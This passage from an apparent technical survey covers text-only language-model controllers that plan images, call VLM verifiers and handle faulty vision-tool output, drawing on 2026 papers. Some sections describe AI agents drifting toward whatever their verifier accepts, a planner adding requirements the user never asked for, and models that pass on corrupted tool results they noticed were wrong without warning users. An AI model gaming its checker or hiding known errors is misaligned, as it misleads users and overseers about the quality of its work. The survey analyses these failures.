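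1. For each box, the software starts a separate image containing only that object and the background. All these images start from the same noise, which helps keep the lighting and viewpoint consistent.
2. It steers the object into its box.
3. It cuts out the object and places it in the combined image during the early denoising steps, when the generator settles where things go.
4. The generator completes the remaining steps with more freedom, so that the objects blend into one scene.

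For the steering in step 2, the software uses the generator's attention values, which measure how strongly each location in the image is linked to each word. If A contains the values for an object's words, and b is 1 inside its box and 0 outside, the software tries to minimize

E = −Topk(A · b) + 4 · Topk(A · (1 − b))

where Topk is the average of the k largest values. E is low when the word "apple" is strongly linked to locations inside the apple's box and weakly linked to those outside. Before each denoising step, the software adjusts the unfinished image to lower E.

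On average, the method doubled the base generator's accuracy on four kinds of prompt that such models often got wrong: negation, numbers, attributes of particular objects, and spatial relationships. It also made revisions easier. If the user wants the apple further left, the language model changes one number in the plan and the software draws the scene again from the same seed.

Boxes don't record depth. The apple's box lies entirely within the table's, so from the coordinates alone, the apple could be on the table or behind it. *Spatial Chain-of-Thought* (2026) has its planner place boxes on a 1,000 × 1,000 canvas and add words to the prompt when depth matters. *Layer-wise Instance Binding for Regional and Occlusion Control in Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) instead has a language model such as GPT-5-mini number the objects to show which is in front.

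Plans can also specify lettering. In *Planning and Rendering in Concert* (2026), each entry in the plan has a box and the exact text to draw inside it. For the lost tortoise, an entry could reserve a strip for the phone number. However, the paper's generator also receives the planner's internal vectors, which an ordinary tool call wouldn't provide.

Even a detailed plan gives little information about shape. A box can place the tortoise, but it can't show the notch in its shell or the angle of its head. *Think, Plan, Paint* (2026) uses boxes because they are simple and easy to interpret, but acknowledges that other kinds of layout may capture some visual structures or intentions better. A controller also needs a generator that accepts boxes. Lian and colleagues' method requires access to the generator's attention values, so it won't work with a hosted service that takes only a prompt.

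### Pictures written as code

The language model can also write the picture itself, without an image generator. An SVG file can combine shapes, text and embedded photos, and a browser turns it into a picture. The tortoise's poster could be:

```xml
<svg xmlns="http://www.w3.org/2000/svg" viewBox="0 0 600 800">
  <text x="300" y="90" font-size="64" text-anchor="middle">LOST TORTOISE</text>
  <image href="gerald.jpg" x="50" y="130" width="500" height="500"/>
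  <rect x="100" y="680" width="400" height="70" rx="35" fill="gold"/>
  <text x="300" y="728" font-size="40" text-anchor="middle">Call 01632 960 147</text>
</svg>
```

The code sets a canvas 600 units wide and 800 high and puts the phone number on a gold badge that starts 680 units from the top. The controller can make the badge orange by changing one word, and nothing else in the picture moves. The letters come from a font, so the generator can't misspell or distort them. The code refers to the owner's photo by file name, which preserves the tortoise's likeness without a description.

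Exact code can still produce a bad picture. The phone number is about 350 units wide in Arial and fits on the 400-unit badge, but in Courier it is 432 units wide and sticks out at both ends. The code doesn't name a font, so the controller can't predict which will happen. It also can't determine from the filename `gerald.jpg` whether the photo is blurred or the tortoise is half out of the frame.

In *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*, Willison (2026) describes asking Google's Gemini 4 Neon for a 1970s-style SVG poster about the recovery of the kākāpō, a flightless parrot from New Zealand. The model searched for figures, all of which Willison checked and found correct, and wrote the poster. But AI Studio, the application it was running in, doesn't render SVG files, so the model couldn't see its mistakes. Willison sent screenshots of the faults,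 including text that didn't fit its badge, and the model corrected the code.

Willison prefers code for diagrams, posters, interfaces, charts and game assets, mainly because people can edit each element afterwards. Dedicated image models produce flat pictures, so a user can describe a change but can't move a single element directly. The same code-based approach works with web pages, PDFs and scripts for 3D software. Willison still considers image models useful when the result should look like a photograph.

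Gemini 4 Neon produces text but can take images, so it isn't a text-only model. Willison attributes the recent progress to better visual reasoning as well as better design, and a model without image input may not have improved as much. Such a model could write the same kind of code but couldn't have used the screenshots. Willison would have had to describe each fault in words, or a vision tool would have had to find it.

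## Checking an image the controller cannot see

A text-only controller can check a generated picture by calling a verifier, a VLM that compares the image with the request and reports in text. The file name doesn't show how the picture turned out, but with the verifier's report the controller can have faults corrected before the user sees them.

### From a request to a list of checks

Suppose the organiser of a village fete asks for a sign for the cake stall. It should be a watercolour of a three-tier cake with six candles, all lit, a blue jug to the left of the cake, a striped awning above and the words "CAKE STALL". The work goes like this:

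1. The controller splits the request into yes-or-no questions. This one gives eight, covering the style, the tiers, the number of candles, whether they are lit, the jug, its position, the awning and the lettering.
2. The image generator makes `stall_01.png`.
3. The verifier answers each question from the image.
4. The software adds the failures to the controller's context as text.
5. The controller writes a new prompt, or asks an editing model to change the existing picture, and the verifier checks the result.

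The loop ends when every check passes or the attempts run out, in which case the software returns the version with the best result. An invented report on the first image could be:

```json
{
  "image": "stall_01.png",
  "passed": 6,
  "failed": [
    {"check": "Are there exactly six candles?", "seen": "five candles"},
    {"check": "Is the jug to the left of the cake?", "seen": "jug on the right"}
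  ]
}
```

A text-only controller can split the request into questions, but it needs a vision tool to answer them and cannot independently confirm the answers.

### M3: one fault at a time

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *M3*, divide the work among five roles. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small VLM, fills all of them except the editor's.

| Role | Task | Sees the image? |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Turns the request into a checklist | No |
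| Checker | Decides whether the image meets one requirement | Yes |
| Refiner | Turns a failure into an edit instruction, in the same call | Yes |
| Editor | Changes the image | Yes |
| Verifier | Compares the edited image with the best one so far | Yes |

M3's checker does what the verifier does in the cake-stall example. The part that M3 calls the "verifier" only decides whether an edit made the picture better, worse or neither, and M3 keeps only the edits judged better.

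M3 runs for at most five rounds. In each round, it makes up to two attempts to fix a failed requirement, and if both fail, it skips that requirement from then on. Suppose two of the cake stall's eight requirements fail and M3 fixes each on the first attempt. This fairly easy case takes two edits and 13 VLM calls: one to write the checklist, eight to check the image, two to compare edits and two to recheck the repaired items.

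Qwen-Image had nearly reached the maximum score on GenEval, a benchmark of object counts, colours and positions, so Yang and colleagues wrote a harder version to test M3. On this version, M3 raised Qwen-Image's overall score from 0.81 to 0.87 and its score for positions from 0.26 to 0.54. On OneIG-EN, a broader test, the overall score rose only from 0.522 to 0.532, and the score for fidelity to the prompt fell slightly, from 0.885 to 0.882.

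The M3-Hybrid variant is closer to a text-only controller. A rule-based program, which cannot see the image, writes the checklist and fills in templates for the edit instructions. A 7B multimodal model answers the questions and makes the edits. On the original GenEval, this raised the 7B model's score from 0.77 to 0.80. The score for matching colours to objects rose from 0.60 to 0.69, but the score for positions rose only from 0.57 to 0.58. Simple rules can evidently turn "the chair is orange" into a useful edit instruction, but they did little to correct misplaced objects.

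### ComfyClaw's score

ComfyUI is a program in which people build image pipelines from connected components. *COMFYCLAW* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that edits these pipelines, so it can rewrite the prompt, change the generator's settings or redraw one region. In one analysis, only 39 percent of its edits changed prompt text.

A text-only call splits the request into questions once. After each image, a single call with the picture answers all of them, lists faults by region and gives the image a "detail score" s out of ten, for quality and overall fit to the prompt. If the image passes p of n requirements, its score is

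r = 0.6 · p/n + 0.4 · s/10

The loop stops when r exceeds a threshold or the attempts run out, and it returns the image with the highest r.

The weights allow a high detail score to make up for a missing requirement. If the cake-stall picture passes seven of eight checks and has a detail score of 9, then r = 0.525 + 0.36 = 0.885. A version that passes all eight with a detail score of 7 gets 0.6 + 0.28 = 0.88, so the agent would return the first picture despite its fault. If that fault were a misspelt word on a sign, the organiser would surely prefer the second. A safer rule would compare the number of passed checks first and use the detail score only to break ties.

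With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent and Z-Image-Turbo as the generator, the average score over four benchmarks rose from 67.94 for a single attempt to 77.78. Some of that gain comes from "skills", instructions that the agent writes for itself after earlier jobs. Across all the models tested, Li and colleagues attribute 4 points of a total gain of about 10 to skills, which leaves about 6 for checking and repair. Two human annotators also rated the results higher, at 4.53 out of 5 on average against 4.26 for single attempts, and the difference was larger with a second generator.

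It's unclear whether ComfyClaw's planner sees the image. The message it receives contains only text, including the request, the current prompt and the verifier's report, so a text-only model could take its place. But all the agent models are multimodal, and one figure's caption describes the agent as inspecting the current image.

### How much of the gain comes from checking

Many 2026 systems also search the web and reason about the request before drawing, so their total gains overstate the value of checking. In *RS-Gen*, Bian, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added their components one at a time. Qwen-Image's score rose from 0.510 to 0.823 on a version of WISE, a benchmark of images that require world knowledge. Search and reasoning added 0.209 of that gain, while the final loop of generating, checking and correcting added 0.029. On RISEBench, which tests image edits that require reasoning,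 the loop added 3.9 of the 19.7 points gained.

*GenAgent* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a planner that does see the image, a 7B VLM trained to write a prompt, look at the result and decide whether to try again. On GenEval++, a harder version of GenEval, the generator scored 0.325 with the user's prompts, 0.482 with one rewritten prompt and 0.561 when the VLM could also revise after looking. Looking therefore accounted for a third of the gain, and on WISE for only about a seventh. Before training, the same VLM gained almost nothing from looking at its images, so seeing them helped little until it had learned to act on them. A third round added less than the second, and Jiang and colleagues consider two rounds the best balance of quality and efficiency.

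Checking contributed more in a system from October 2026. *ImageRSI* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 431 complex requests, counting an image as right only if it met every item on its checklist. The generator succeeded on 38.3 percent of requests alone, 53.4 percent with a better first prompt, and 65.7 percent with at most one repair. The system's prompt rewriter works from text, including the list of faults, but a separate step that suggests repairs receives the image.

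*GenDAG* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) is the most recent of these systems and takes the most compute to run. It uses one multimodal model to plan a set of operations for each request, check the image and revise the prompt. The plan can include a checking loop with up to two revisions, and a final check allows up to three more images. On GenEval2, a test of composition, the open generator Qwen-Image-2.1 scored 15.00 alone, 55.19 with Qwen's own prompt rewriting and 79.53 with GenDAG. On WISE, the three scores were 45.90, 71.30 and 88.70.

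Only 17.75 percent of the images from GenDAG's initial plans passed every final check, and a regenerated image replaced the first in 67 percent of runs. On WISE, a request took an average of 54 calls to the multimodal model, 340,000 tokens and 3.2 image requests. On T2I-CoReBench, which tests composition and reasoning, the averages were 69 calls and 4.9 image requests. GenDAG raised the score of GPT-Image-2, a strong commercial generator, on four benchmarks but lowered it from 73.52 to 68.75 on AgentGen-Bench, which combines specialist knowledge with lettering.

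| System | Does the planner see the generated image? | Gain from checking and repair |
|---|---|---|
| M3 | No, but the model that writes the edits does | 0.06 on the harder GenEval |
| M3-Hybrid | No, and neither does the program that writes the edits | 0.03 on GenEval |
| ComfyClaw | Unclear | About 6 points over four benchmarks |
| RS-Gen | Unspecified; it acts on a written report | 0.029 on WISE, 3.9 points on RISEBench |
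| GenAgent | Yes | 0.079 on GenEval++, 0.02 on WISE |
| ImageRSI | The prompt rewriter doesn't, but a step that advises it does | 12.3 points on the authors' benchmark |
| GenDAG | Yes, the same model checks it | Not measured separately |

None of the six papers compares the same planner with and without the image, so we don't know how much a text-only controller loses by not seeing it. M3-Hybrid and ImageRSI do show that a loop can work when the part that writes the next instruction receives only text.

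### How far to trust an accepted image

Suppose, for illustration, that the generator meets each of the cake stall's eight requirements with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Then about 43 percent (0.9⁸) of first images meet all eight.

Suppose the verifier passes a requirement with probability 0.95 if the image meets it and 0.2 if it doesn't. It accepts an image only if all eight checks pass, so it accepts

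- 0.95⁸ = 66 percent of fully right images
- 0.95⁷ · 0.2 = 14 percent of images with one fault

Images with more faults rarely get through. Taking all images together, the share of accepted ones that are fully right is

(0.9 · 0.95)⁸ / (0.9 · 0.95 + 0.1 · 0.2)⁸ = (0.855 / 0.875)⁸ ≈ 0.83

The verifier raises the user's chance of a correct image from 43 to 83 percent. But it accepts only 34 percent of images, so the system needs about three attempts on average. Of the images it rejects, 22 percent have no fault.

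This calculation assumes that the verifier's mistakes are independent of the generator's, but they may well be related. DALL-E 3 had trouble with positions partly because its captioner did, and a verifier built on that captioner would probably have missed the same errors. Suppose the generator puts the jug on the correct side only half the time, and the verifier passes the jug's position 95 percent of the time wherever it is. The other seven requirements stay as before.

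| Jug's position | Images accepted | Accepted images that are fully right |
|---|---|---|
| Both models reliable, as above | 34% | 83% |
| Only the generator is weak | 23% | 70% |
| Only the verifier is blind to it | 37% | 77% |
| Both | 37% | 43% |

Either weakness alone has a limited effect, but together they reduce the figure to 43 percent. More attempts don't help, because the verifier never reports the fault. The controller gets no warning, and the acceptance rate is slightly higher than with two reliable models.

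If the controller misreads the request, it can put the same error in both the image prompt and the checks. In one of Bai and colleagues' examples, the request describes what is left of a melted snowman, including a scarf on a fence post, and asks for the scene before it melted. GEMS, another image agent, wrote a prompt with one scarf on the snowman and a second on the fence. One of its check questions was whether a red scarf hung on the post, so the faulty image passed. GenDAG works out the earlier scene first and uses it for both the prompt and the checks. This prevents the error GEMS made, but if GenDAG infers the wrong scene, its checks will approve an image with the same mistake.

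A verifier from a different model family, or a specialist such as an object detector for counts, is less likely to share the generator's weaknesses. The choice of verifier strongly affected how much ImageRSI improved on its generator. On another benchmark, the generator alone succeeded on 22.4 percent of requests. ImageRSI raised this only to 24.2 percent when Qwen3.6-Plus judged the images, but to 44.2 percent with GPT-6-Astra and 48.2 percent with a 27B judge that Han and colleagues trained for the task.

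### What a fault report leaves out

Eight yes-or-no answers show which requirements failed but give the controller little other information about the picture, and the right repair often depends on that information. If the checker reports five candles instead of six, the sixth may be missing or hidden behind another. The editor should add a candle if one is missing, but move one if it is hidden. An optional version of ImageRSI's checker marks a count as "unknown" when something blocks the view, which at least stops the controller from treating a hidden candle as a missing one.

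ComfyClaw's reports are more detailed, giving each fault a region, a type, a description, a severity and suggested fixes from a fixed list. This detail helps the controller choose its next step, but the verifier then makes part of that choice, and the controller can't judge whether a suggested fix suits the image. A controller that can question the verifier could ask, for example, whether anything is in front of the candles.

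Reports also tend to omit what is good about an image. The organiser might love the loose brushwork on the icing, but it isn't in the requirements, so the report will leave it out and the next prompt won't include an instruction to keep it.

### Repairs that break something else

A new prompt usually produces a whole new picture, which may fail requirements that the first one met. Suppose the first cake-stall image has one fault and the new prompt is certain to fix it. If the generator meets each of the other seven requirements with probability 0.9, the new image meets all of them with probability 0.9⁷, or 48 percent. An edit that fixes the fault and preserves each of the other seven with probability 0.98 succeeds 87 percent of the time. A controller with access to an editing model should therefore normally use it for small faults.

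Han and colleagues measured how much the repair instruction matters. All their methods started from the same first image and could make at most one more.

| Second attempt | Fully right (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 53.4 |
| Same prompt again, judge picks the better image | 55.0 |
| Rewriter told only that the image failed | 56.6 |
| Rewriter told what was wrong | 57.8 |
| Rewriter told what was wrong and made to keep every original requirement | 65.7 |

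Telling the rewriter what was wrong, with no other change, helped with only about five more of the 431 requests than just rejecting the result did. Making it keep the full list of requirements helped with about 34 more. A text-only controller can easily do the same, since the original requirements are already in its context.

One test image, of a radiation laboratory, failed two of its ten checks. After a rejection that gave no reasons, the second image had three assistants instead of two and failed four checks. Some of ComfyClaw's revisions also made the image worse. When it was trying to put a clock to the left of three glass pigs, one attempt removed the clock. ComfyClaw recovered because it keeps the best version so far, and a text-only controller can do the same by keeping a list of file names and scores.

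M3's safeguard is limited because M3 never rechecks a requirement that has passed. If a later edit removes a candle, only the overall comparison of the two images can catch the loss. GenDAG repeats its final checks on each new image and replaces the old one only if more of them pass. But it counts all checks equally, so a new image that fixes two small details and loses the jug would still replace the old one.

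### Satisfying the verifier instead of the user

Each retry is another chance for the verifier to accept a faulty image. Suppose the generator can't spell "CAKE STALL". With the earlier illustrative numbers, the verifier still has an 8 percent chance of accepting each image. The chance that it accepts a misspelt sign is 22 percent over three attempts and 56 percent over ten. Limiting attempts therefore protects the user as well as saving money, provided the controller reports the remaining failures when it stops.

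The controller writes each revision to correct what the verifier reported rather than retrying at random, so over several rounds the picture can drift towards whatever that verifier accepts. ImageRSI's scorer doesn't receive the generation prompt, so a persuasive prompt can't influence the score. But its judge had a false-accept rate of 24.8 percent, presumably the share of faulty images it let through, compared with about 10 percent in the illustrative example.

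Systems that learn from earlier jobs can store these preferences. ImageRSI keeps a library of advice on writing prompts, and a full library raised its success rate from 55.7 to 65.7 percent. A language model wrote that advice from Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts on other requests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored the final test, so some of the ten-point gain may reflect what Gemini tends to accept. ComfyClaw likewise tests new skills with its own verifier, though its human ratings suggest people liked the results too.

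The checklist can also contain items the user never wanted. For the prompt "a photo of four cell phones", M3's planner added an item about colour diversity, and the system recoloured the phones blue, green, purple and red. Yang and colleagues present this as aesthetic awareness, but someone who wanted four ordinary black phones would have received a worse picture, even though it scored higher. The checklist is short and in plain language, so a controller could show it to the user before generating anything and let them delete such items.

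## When a vision tool returns something wrong

Suppose a user photographs the pressure gauge on a home boiler and asks whether the system needs topping up. The needle is at 0.6 bar, which is too low, but the vision tool returns "1.6 bar". Anything between 1 and 2 bar is normal, so the controller answers that the pressure is fine. If the tool had returned 16 bar, general knowledge would have been enough to detect the mistake, because the safety valve on such a boiler opens at about 3 bar.

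A text-only controller can check a tool's output against its own general knowledge, the user's message and other tools' output, but not against the picture. It therefore has no direct way to tell a plausible error from a fact.

Some errors do no harm. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) counts a tool's error as critical only if it makes the final result worse. A reading of 0.5 bar would also have been wrong, but the user would have received the right advice.

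### How an error passes along the chain

The boiler question takes three steps. The tool has to find the right dial, since there may be a temperature gauge beside it, and then read the needle. The controller has to apply the right rule to the reading. If these steps go right 95, 90 and 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the whole chain goes right

0.95 · 0.90 · 0.90 ≈ 0.77

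or 77 percent of the time. But glare on the glass could make several steps fail on the same photo. If the failures overlap as much as possible, only 10 percent of the chains contain an error and 90 percent go right. If they never overlap, 5 + 10 + 10 = 25 percent contain one and 75 percent go right.

An early error can also cause a later one. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied puzzles in which a model has to infer a rule from example pictures and apply it to a new one. A model that misperceives the examples will usually infer the wrong rule, however well it reasons. About 80 percent of the failures they inspected began with a perception error. They assigned each failure to the first step that went wrong, so the other 20 percent doesn't include reasoning mistakes that followed a misperception.

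A developer can allow for this dependence by measuring each step only on cases where the earlier steps went right. With rates measured that way, the product gives the chain's success rate exactly:

P(all right) = P(step 1) · P(step 2 | step 1) · P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2)

Misreading a diagram can make a model fail a problem it could solve from the text alone. *Lost in Perception* (2026) describes this happening with physics and geometry problems. When a verified caption replaced the models' own reading of the diagram, they solved a substantial fraction of the problems they had failed, but not all of them.

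A flawed chain can still end in the right answer. *Do You See Me* (2025) checked responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet by hand and found perception errors in 29.0 percent of those with a correct final answer. The 77 percent is therefore an estimate of how often every step goes right, and the share of right answers may be higher.

### Where the failures arise

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenVLHarness*, sorted failed runs of a tool-using model into categories. Here they are, applied to the boiler:

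| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool not called | The controller gives advice without having any tool read the gauge |
| Output wrong | The tool returns 1.6 bar instead of 0.6 |
| Output in an unusable form | The tool returns the needle's correct pixel coordinates, and the controller can't convert them to a pressure |
| Output ignored | The tool returns 0.6 bar, and the controller advises as if it were 1.6 |
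| Reasoning error | The controller uses the 0.6 but wrongly takes 0.5 to be the minimum |

A further category covers ambiguous questions and faulty answer keys. The runs came from Qwen3-VL-8B, a small VLM with nine tools, on 22 benchmarks. Kimi K3, a stronger multimodal model, received the images, the correct answer and the full record for each of 9,893 failed runs, and chose one main cause for each. On a sample of 100, human annotators agreed with its choice 92 percent of the time. The table gives the percentage of failures due to each cause, averaged over the benchmarks in each area. Zhou and colleagues reported unusable and ignored outputs as one category.

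| Area | Not called | Wrong | Unusable or ignored | Reasoning | Question or key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating objects | 9 | 75 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Visual search and research | 49 | 16 | 3 | 24 | 8 |
| General questions | 37 | 12 | 8 | 39 | 5 |
| Spatial reasoning | 49 | 6 | 5 | 40 | 0 |

Wrong tool output was the main cause of errors on tasks that relied mostly on the tools, especially for images with more than 25 objects, where the detector missed some objects and merged others. On other tasks, errors more often came from the model failing to call a tool or reasoning badly.

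The balance would probably be different for a text-only controller, which has no visual information if it skips its tools. Qwen3-VL-8B received the image, so it could skip a tool and rely on its own vision. Zhou and colleagues' software also drew masks and depth maps as pictures, which a text-only controller couldn't inspect, so more of its tools' output might be unusable.

*SCOPE* (Hindsbo, Ehsani and Mishra, 2026), a robotics study, comes closer to the text-only arrangement. Its controllers were small text-only models that steered a simulated security camera and called VLMs to count objects, read signs and answer questions. Across 19 pairings of controller and VLM, tested on 536 tasks, stronger controllers chose tools better and hallucinated less. Once the controller was capable enough, perception became the main bottleneck.

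### Trusting a tool over the picture

Sun and colleagues were among the first to study "silent" errors, where a tool returns a wrong result with no error message. They gave five language models arithmetic problems and the output of a broken calculator that changed a digit, shifted the magnitude or reversed the sign. The models often copied the wrong result, and accuracy fell as much as 47 points below their best without a calculator. A short warning that the tool could be wrong helped the weaker models most. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, the warning raised its accuracy from 46 to 81 percent, while Gemini 1.5 rose only from 93 to 95.

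Warnings helped models much less in catching a vision tool's mistakes. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro received pictures from a simulated home along with an object detector's output, and had to accept or reject that output. Their best F1 scores were 69 and 67 out of 100, and neither rose by more than a point when the prompt included a warning, a confidence score or a checklist. Both models could see the pictures, but a text-only controller would have to infer the mistake from the task, for example if the user had asked for a tomato and the detector listed only apples.

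In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how tool output changed the answers of Qwen3-VL-30B, a model that received the image and could call tools such as a text reader and a detector. They made the model commit to an answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 calls. The output turned a wrong answer into a right one in 11.8 percent of calls and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.9 percent.

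To find out whether faulty output caused some of this harm, they had a VLM check a sample of tool calls against the images. In 309 cases, the model had the right answer before the tool returned wrong output. The model's answer then became wrong in 43 of those cases (13.9 percent). This estimate is rough because two runs of the checking VLM disagreed on 35 percent of the sample about whether the output was correct or could be checked.

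In a more controlled test, Liu and colleagues inserted text stating that a detector had found nothing, even though the object was known to be in the photo. The model then gave an average probability of 0.142 that the object was visible, compared with 0.993 after a true report. Instructing the model to distrust tools that contradicted the image raised the average only to 0.461.

In the other 266 of the 309 cases, the model kept its right answer. Some of the faulty outputs may not have mattered to the question, but in other cases the model presumably avoided the error because it could see the image itself. A text-only controller can't see the image, so its risk is probably higher than 13.9 percent.

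### Worse than no tool

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared faulty tools with no information. Its agents worked with text, searching Wikipedia pages or using a calculator. Only the tool's returns changed, while the prompt and available actions stayed the same. HotpotQA questions require facts from several pages, and the F1 score measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. FEVER asks whether a claim is true.

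| Model and task | True returns | No information | Misleading returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA (F1) | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA (F1) | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FEVER (accuracy) | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, calculator (accuracy) | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

In every row, the agent would have done better with no information than with misleading returns. This was also true when the misleading passages came from pages on closely related topics, and Qwen scored 9.5 on HotpotQA in that case. But when only the first search result was misleading, it scored 39.1, not far below its score with true returns.

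*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* also reports that agents usually recover from a single error. The researchers took successful runs on HotpotQA, replaced one important tool output with a faulty one, and let the agent continue with unaltered tools. The agent still reached the right answer in 87.5 percent of the runs they judged. In 54.8 percent, it did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. The agents often noticed when evidence was missing or plainly irrelevant, but they usually missed false evidence that was fluently written.

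Vision tools fall somewhere between these conditions. Most of a good describer's output is right, so it is too pessimistic to assume that the text is constantly misleading. But a describer that misreads the boiler gauge once may well misread it again, since the photo hasn't changed. The controller could then receive the same error after every follow-up question, with no sound evidence to correct it.

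### Plausible errors

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) varied how believable the errors were. It tested 14 models with a search engine, a code executor and a sub-agent, a second language model that summarizes documents for the first. When a model was asked who is chancellor of Germany, the search results might name Olaf Scholz (a former chancellor), name an invented person, or give the number 11. The models passed on believable errors like Scholz in 68.0 percent of cases, invented or implausible answers in 36.9 percent, and unrelated ones like "11" in 12.6 percent.

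The plausible falsehoods also misled models on questions they had answered correctly without searching. The models adopted the corrupted result for 56.4 percent of these questions. In a smaller test with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, the rates ranged from 33.3 to 40.0 percent.

The models adopted 35.5 percent of the code executor's results that were wrong by up to a factor of two and 24.5 percent of those that were further off. Yang and colleagues also presented the same false content to six of the models in three ways: as a tool's return, as information from the user, and under a heading that marked it as context. The presentation made a large difference to how often the models adopted the content, as the table shows in percent.

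| Source of the content | As a tool return | From the user | Under a heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 75.4 | 77.4 | 82.7 |
| Sub-agent | 39.0 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Code executor | 40.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

The three conditions also differed in which tools the model could use and how the exchange was laid out, so presentation may not explain the whole gap for code. Presentation made little difference for the sub-agent's summaries.

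The models sometimes noticed an error and passed it on anyway. In runs where two Qwen models gave a corrupted calculation as their answer, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88 to 96 percent of the time and included the correct value 64 to 73 percent of the time. Across search and code, only 4.2 percent of the final answers that contained corrupted content included a warning to the user.

None of these tools handled images, so the percentages don't carry over directly to vision. The overall pattern probably does, and it may be stronger, because a model can remember a chancellor's name or redo a multiplication but can't know from training what a user's gauge shows. The models adopted false claims more often about papers published after their training data ended than about older ones, and more often about facts that change quickly, and a new photograph is similarly unfamiliar to a model.

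The sub-agent is the closest parallel to a describer, because both report on material for another model. In a test with questions about long documents, a false claim in the sub-agent's report reached the final answer 94.7 percent of the time. The rate was still 91.9 percent on questions the other model had answered correctly without the report.

### Getting a second reading

The obvious remedy is to ask another tool. Suppose two gauge readers are each right 90 percent of the time, and a reader that makes an error is equally likely to return any of five wrong values. If their errors are independent, both return the right value on 81 percent of photos and the same wrong value on only 0.2 percent. When they agree, they are right

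0.81 / (0.81 + 0.002) ≈ 99.8 percent

of the time. But now suppose glare leads both readers to the same wrong value on 5 percent of photos, and each also makes an error of its own on another 5 percent. They agree on 90 percent of photos and are right on 85, so agreement means a 94 percent chance of being right, little better than one reader's 90. A VLM and a conventional program that measures the needle's angle would therefore be a better pair than two similar VLMs.

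If the readers give different answers, the controller needs a third source to determine which one is right. The user is often the best one available. A person can answer a question like "Is the needle to the left or right of the 1?" in seconds.

The controller can also send one tool the same request in two different wordings. In an example from OpenVLHarness, GPT-6 Sol had to count the pills in a photo that showed 139. A search for "pill" found 134, and a search for "round pill" found 72, most of which the first search had also found. GPT-6 Sol used a program to merge the two sets without counting any pill twice. The first merge failed without an error message, but the model identified the result as impossible and had the program rewritten. The second merge added five pills that the first search had missed, giving the correct total. GPT-6 Sol could see the photo, but the merge used only the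 detections' masks and boxes, so a text-only controller could have done the same. The example was hand-picked, so it is weak evidence of how often the method works.

Repeating a question verbatim is a weaker check. Zhang and colleagues tried accepting a search result only if repeated queries returned sufficiently consistent results. With Qwen2.5-7B and heavy corruption, this check rejected nearly all the bad results, but scores improved only modestly because the agent then had to answer from its own knowledge. With Llama 3.1 8B, the check lowered scores. A text-only controller that rejects its describer's output has even less to answer from, so it needs another tool or a way to decline to answer. Repetition also can't catch a mistake that the describer makes every time.

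Telling models to be careful has a modest effect. Yang and colleagues told six models to verify doubtful results with further tool calls. The share of corrupted calculations that the models accepted fell from 40.2 to 30.4 percent, but the share of corrupted search results fell only from 75.4 to 70.0 percent. Accuracy hardly changed when the tools worked correctly. Telling the models to compare results with their own knowledge made them accept even fewer corrupted results from search and sub-agents, but they also rejected some correct ones. That instruction would do little for a gauge reading, because a text-only controller has hardly any knowledge of its own to compare it with.

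Liu and colleagues instead tried to prevent unhelpful calls. They used a small statistical model that allows or blocks each call based on the text of the run so far. This cut the average number of calls from 2.73 to 1.02 per question and, when the model was trained on similar tasks, raised accuracy from 70.83 to 72.48 percent. The model doesn't need access to the image, so it could work with a text-only controller, but blocking a call could then deprive the controller of its only information about the image.

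### Checks in code and incomplete returns

A program can reject impossible values by checking that a pressure lies within the dial's range, that every box falls inside the image, or that the number of items in a list matches the stated count. These checks take little compute and work even when the controller misses the error, but the 1.6 bar reading would pass all of them. The code can also be faulty. In OpenVLHarness's failed runs on one spatial benchmark, the critic marked 87 percent of coding tool calls as incorrect.

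Incomplete returns need a different response from false ones. If a transcription stops halfway, the controller should call the tool again. If it is complete but contradicts the user, another call to the same tool may just repeat the error, and an independent source is more useful. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, tested whether a model's own probabilities could separate the two cases. For a return x of n tokens, they computed

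S₀ = −(1/n) · log P(x | tool format)

S₁ = −(1/n) · log P(x | tool format and conversation)

G = S₁ − S₀

S₀ measures how surprising the return is given only the tool it came from, and S₁ measures how surprising it is given the conversation as well. The conversation should make a true return easier to predict, and G was negative for all 53 true returns in a test that used customer-service records and Qwen3-8B.

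When an error message replaced the record, S₀ rose in every case. When a false payment identifier replaced the real one, S₀ showed no consistent change. G rose in 30 of the 31 cases where the real identifier had appeared earlier in the conversation, and in none of the six where it hadn't. G was also unreliable for detecting false order statuses, since recognizing those often required reasoning about the shop's rules. These were text records, but the same limit should apply to images. A false gauge reading can raise G only if the true value, or something close to it, is already in the controller's context.

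An error message is also the easiest kind of incomplete return to detect. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, found that for most of them the main problem was a partial return, either from the online service or from the code that connected it to the agent. A vision tool can help detect this by sending a count with its results, such as "6 lines found", so a program can check whether all six arrived. The count reveals lines lost on the way to the controller, but not lines the text reader missed.

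### Confidence values and declining to answer

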